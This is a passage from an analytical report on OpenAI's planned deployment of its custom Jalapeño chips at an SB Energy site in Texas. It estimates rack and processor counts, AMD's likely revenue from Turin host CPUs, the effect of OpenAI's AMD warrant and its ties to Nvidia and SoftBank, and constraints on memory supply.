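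Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's next goal is 100 MW. That would take about 560 to 620 rack pairs, with 71,000 to 80,000 Jalapeño chips and 18,000 to 20,000 Turins. Shan and colleagues expect the obstacles to be mostly physical: how many chips the suppliers can make, how well OpenAI and its partners can run the data centres, and how quickly they can detect and recover from failures.

### Talks about a site in Texas

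On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported the first specific plan for a large Jalapeño site. Citing people familiar with the talks, it said OpenAI was in discussions with SB Energy, a data-centre and power developer majority-owned by SoftBank, to deploy about 300 MW of the chips. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) relayed the report the next day.

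Faisal (2026) gives more details in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, a second-hand summary on a Pakistani technology site. The talks concern a 1.2 GW site near Austin, where SB Energy plans two buildings of about 300 MW and 450 MW. OpenAI is also discussing other sites for the chips. Faisal adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI, SB Energy and SoftBank did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

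OpenAI may already have committed to renting this site. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had signed a 1.2 GW lease with SB Energy, and that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in the company. 东方财富网's *OpenAI计划打造定制芯片数据中心 已与软银旗下SB Energy开始洽谈* (2026) says that SB Energy is to build a 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI in Milam County, north-east of Austin. If this is the same site, whether OpenAI will move in is less uncertain than which chips it will install, and the plan would be more likely to go ahead than if the talks were about an entirely new site.

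The financing is less settled. SB Energy would borrow the construction money and OpenAI would pay rent, so the debt would not be OpenAI's. Faisal reports that lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens and that Broadcom considered supporting the project's credit. Broadcom's current role is unclear. SB Energy had filed to sell shares to the public in September, but that plan is on hold.

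At 18% interest, every $1 billion of debt costs $15 million a month, whether or not the chips in the building work. This makes any delay caused by an untested host even more expensive. OpenAI wouldn't pay the interest directly, but it would probably owe rent on a building it couldn't fully use.

### What 300 MW would hold

A rack pair draws about 161 kW, or 180 kW if the hosts use all the power OpenAI reserves for them. If all 300 MW went to the racks, the site could hold about 1,670 to 1,860 pairs.

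The reports don't say whether the 300 MW covers only the computers or the whole site, so some of it may go to cooling and electrical losses. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes another SB Energy project, a campus with 8 GW for computing and 10 GW of new power generation. By that ratio, roughly 240 MW of the 300 MW would reach the racks. The actual figure may be higher, since some of the Ohio generation could be spare capacity.

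| | All 300 MW for the racks | 240 MW for the racks |
|---|---|---|
| Rack pairs | 1,670–1,860 | 1,330–1,490 |
| Jalapeño chips | 213,000–239,000 | 171,000–191,000 |
| Turin CPUs | 53,000–60,000 | 43,000–48,000 |
| Host memory, at 1.5 TB per tray | 40–45 petabytes | 32–36 petabytes |

OpenAI's all-in figure of 1.18 kW per chip gives a higher estimate of 254,000 Jalapeño chips and 64,000 Turins. But if that figure reflects typical use, a building filled on that basis would have little spare power when many chips draw their maximum at once, so the table's lower estimate is safer.

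The site would be about 100 times as large as the biggest single Jalapeño network, counting that network as 16 rack pairs. At that scale, even rare host faults would be routine. For example, a fault that affects one processor in a thousand each year would occur about once a week across 50,000 Turins.

The chips are not due in large numbers until late 2027, and by then OpenAI could have moved some or all of these hosts from Turin to AMD's newer Venice. This would make little difference to AMD's revenue, because the top Venice costs almost the same as the top Turin did at launch. However, the number of processors could change if OpenAI redesigned the host tray around Venice.

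### What AMD would earn

The estimates below multiply AMD's launch prices by the full range of 43,000 to 60,000 processors. For comparison, AMD's data-centre business had revenue of $8.546 billion from July to September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

| Turin model | Launch price | AMD's revenue from 300 MW | Share of one quarter's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
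| 9335 (32 cores) | $3,178 | $140–190 million | 1.6–2.2% |
| 9575F (64 cores) | $11,791 | $500–700 million | 5.9–8.2% |
| 9965 (192 cores) | $14,813 | $630–880 million | 7.4–10.3% |

The host rack's power draw makes the 9335 the least likely of the three. A 30% discount would reduce the 9575F estimate to $350–490 million. Shortages could raise the price.

Comparing the order with a single quarter's revenue makes it look bigger than it is, because OpenAI would not install 300 MW in three months. Spread over a year, the 9575F estimate comes to $125–175 million a quarter, or 1.5% to 2% of AMD's latest quarterly data-centre revenue.

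AMD's business should also be much larger by the time OpenAI needs most of the hosts. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and about 80% of it to come from data-centre products, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*. AMD's revenue was $13.4 billion in the third quarter, 16% more than in the second, and the company forecasts about $17 billion for the fourth. Revenue for the second to fourth quarters would total about $42 billion. Growth of 80% on that alone would put 2027 revenue above $75 billion, including at least $60 billion from data centres. A 300 MW order of 9575Fs would then be about 1% of a year's data-centre revenue.

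Turin is selling well without Jalapeño. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled, and that Turin is now the most widely used EPYC generation in public clouds. Su cited AI agents as a big reason. She also said AMD had won major "head node" orders from several of the largest model developers. A head node manages other machines, so the term could include hosts for accelerators. OpenAI's choice of Turin would fit, although AMD may have meant other orders.

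AMD could gain far more than the Texas order is worth if OpenAI also chooses its host processors for the second and third generations of the chip. OpenAI plans 10 GW of its own accelerators by the end of 2029. If every rack used the same design and 9575F hosts, it would need 1.4 million to 2 million processors, worth $17–23 billion at list price. The real figure will differ because most of the 10 GW will probably be later chips, which may use more power each, need fewer hosts or use another company's hosts.

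But Jalapeño also competes with AMD's own accelerators for OpenAI's power capacity. At list price, a 9575F host earns AMD about $2,950 per Jalapeño chip. If OpenAI gave the same power to AMD's Helios racks, AMD would sell it the accelerators as well as the CPUs. The Turin order therefore leaves AMD better off than if OpenAI had chosen a Xeon or Vera host, but worse off than if OpenAI had bought more AMD accelerators instead.

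### The warrants

On 6 October 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 GW of AMD accelerators over several years, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026. AMD expected the agreement to bring in tens of billions of dollars, far more than the Turin processors in a 300 MW site would.

In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million of its shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The first depends on the first gigawatt, and later ones depend on further purchases. AMD's share price must also reach set targets, rising to $600 for the last stage. AMD's latest profit per share implies about 1.66 billion shares, so the full warrant amounts to roughly a tenth of the company.

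OpenAI has probably not earned any of the shares yet. It expected to start using Helios racks in the fourth quarter of 2026, and AMD was still increasing production in November, so finishing a full gigawatt by early December would have been very fast.

The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to want AMD to do well, but little reason to prefer Turin as a host. The 6 GW covers AMD accelerators, so hosts for Jalapeño presumably don't count towards it. The indirect benefit is also small. AMD's data-centre business had an operating margin of about 34% in the third quarter. At that margin, a $700 million Turin order would earn AMD about $236 million. If OpenAI owned a tenth of AMD, its share of that profit would be about $24 million before tax, or 3% of the order's price. Investors might value a long series of orders more highly than that, but an order for a single site would hardly move AMD's share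 price.

The accelerator agreement more plausibly made AMD easier to work with. It came about a month before OpenAI finished the Jalapeño design, and around the time work on the host tray probably began. Engineers at the two companies would have been in regular contact, and OpenAI could have asked for better prices, early technical help or guaranteed CPU deliveries as part of a larger relationship. This could explain why OpenAI chose AMD over Intel, which Ho's reported reasons don't explain.

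### Nvidia and SoftBank have ties to OpenAI too

OpenAI chose an AMD host processor despite Nvidia's large investment commitments, which suggests that investment did not decide the choice. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. The plan later changed, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a funding round with other investors.

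In August, Nvidia also helped OpenAI rent the Ohio campus, which SB Energy will build and own. Axios reported that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments to SB Energy, under certain conditions, and will be the site's only chip supplier. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the guarantee came out of a restructured deal and backs a first phase of 4.25 GW. Jensen Huang denied that this was circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, and said OpenAI would pay the lease.

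Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, so it could end up owning part of a company whose Texas data centre contains OpenAI's accelerators and AMD's CPUs.

SoftBank has reason to favor a third supplier, Arm, which it controls and whose AGI CPU could one day compete with Turin as a host. OpenAI has close financial ties to the companies behind three server processors, so an outsider could not have predicted its choice from those ties alone.

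A financial motive alone doesn't show that money influenced OpenAI's choice. Stronger evidence would be a contract offering cheaper accelerators in exchange for using EPYC hosts, or an internal test after which managers overruled engineers who preferred another processor. No such contract or test is public. OpenAI would have good technical reasons to use an established x86 host even if it had no stake in AMD's success, so at most the warrant might explain why it chose AMD over another x86 supplier.

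### What OpenAI still buys from others

Even with Jalapeño, OpenAI is far from independent of other chip companies. Nvidia is the exclusive supplier for the Ohio campus, and while that lasts, none of the campus's planned 8 GW of computing can use Jalapeño. The campus would be more than 25 times the size of the 300 MW Texas project, and its first capacity is due in 2028. OpenAI plans to have 30 GW in total by 2030, according to Faisal, and the Texas project would be 1% of that.

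Training is the clearest reason for OpenAI to keep buying other companies' chips, because Jalapeño isn't designed for it. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia for both training and inference until it recently added Cerebras for some inference. OpenAI said then that it was considering using its own chips for training as well.

Even for inference, moving every model to Jalapeño would not be worth the effort. TechInsights points out that companies using OpenAI's models through its API often build their software around one model and expect it to stay available. OpenAI has to write and tune new code for each model family it moves to Jalapeño. This work is worthwhile for a new or heavily used model, but an older one with fewer users can stay on its current GPUs. TechInsights therefore expects OpenAI to add Jalapeño to a mixed fleet rather than replace Nvidia.

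OpenAI's finance chief gives bargaining power as a further reason. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, lists Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank as suppliers of computing, chips, buildings or energy, and writes that keeping "credible choice" among them lets OpenAI hold prices down and move work to whichever system is best for it. A working chip of its own strengthens OpenAI's position even before it has many of them, because a supplier that charges too much can lose future orders to Jalapeño. This bargaining power depends on OpenAI being able to switch, which is another reason to keep several suppliers in use.

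The same logic could apply to host processors. OpenAI already deals with AMD, Nvidia and Arm for CPUs, so AMD can't assume it will also win the next generation.

Jalapeño also changes which companies OpenAI depends on. Shan and colleagues attribute part of the chip's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's profit margin, which they describe as lower but still high, instead of Nvidia's. OpenAI also depends on TSMC, Celestica and AMD for every rack pair.

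Memory may be the hardest part to get. Samsung probably makes Jalapeño's HBM4, according to reports cited by TrendForce. TrendForce also notes that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have already committed their HBM capacity through 2027. The shortage has reportedly led Nvidia to test versions of a future chip with less memory. The Texas site would need 37 to 52 petabytes of HBM4, about 15% more than its host memory. If OpenAI can't get enough, it will build fewer racks, and AMD will sell one fewer Turin for every four Jalapeño chips that can't be built.
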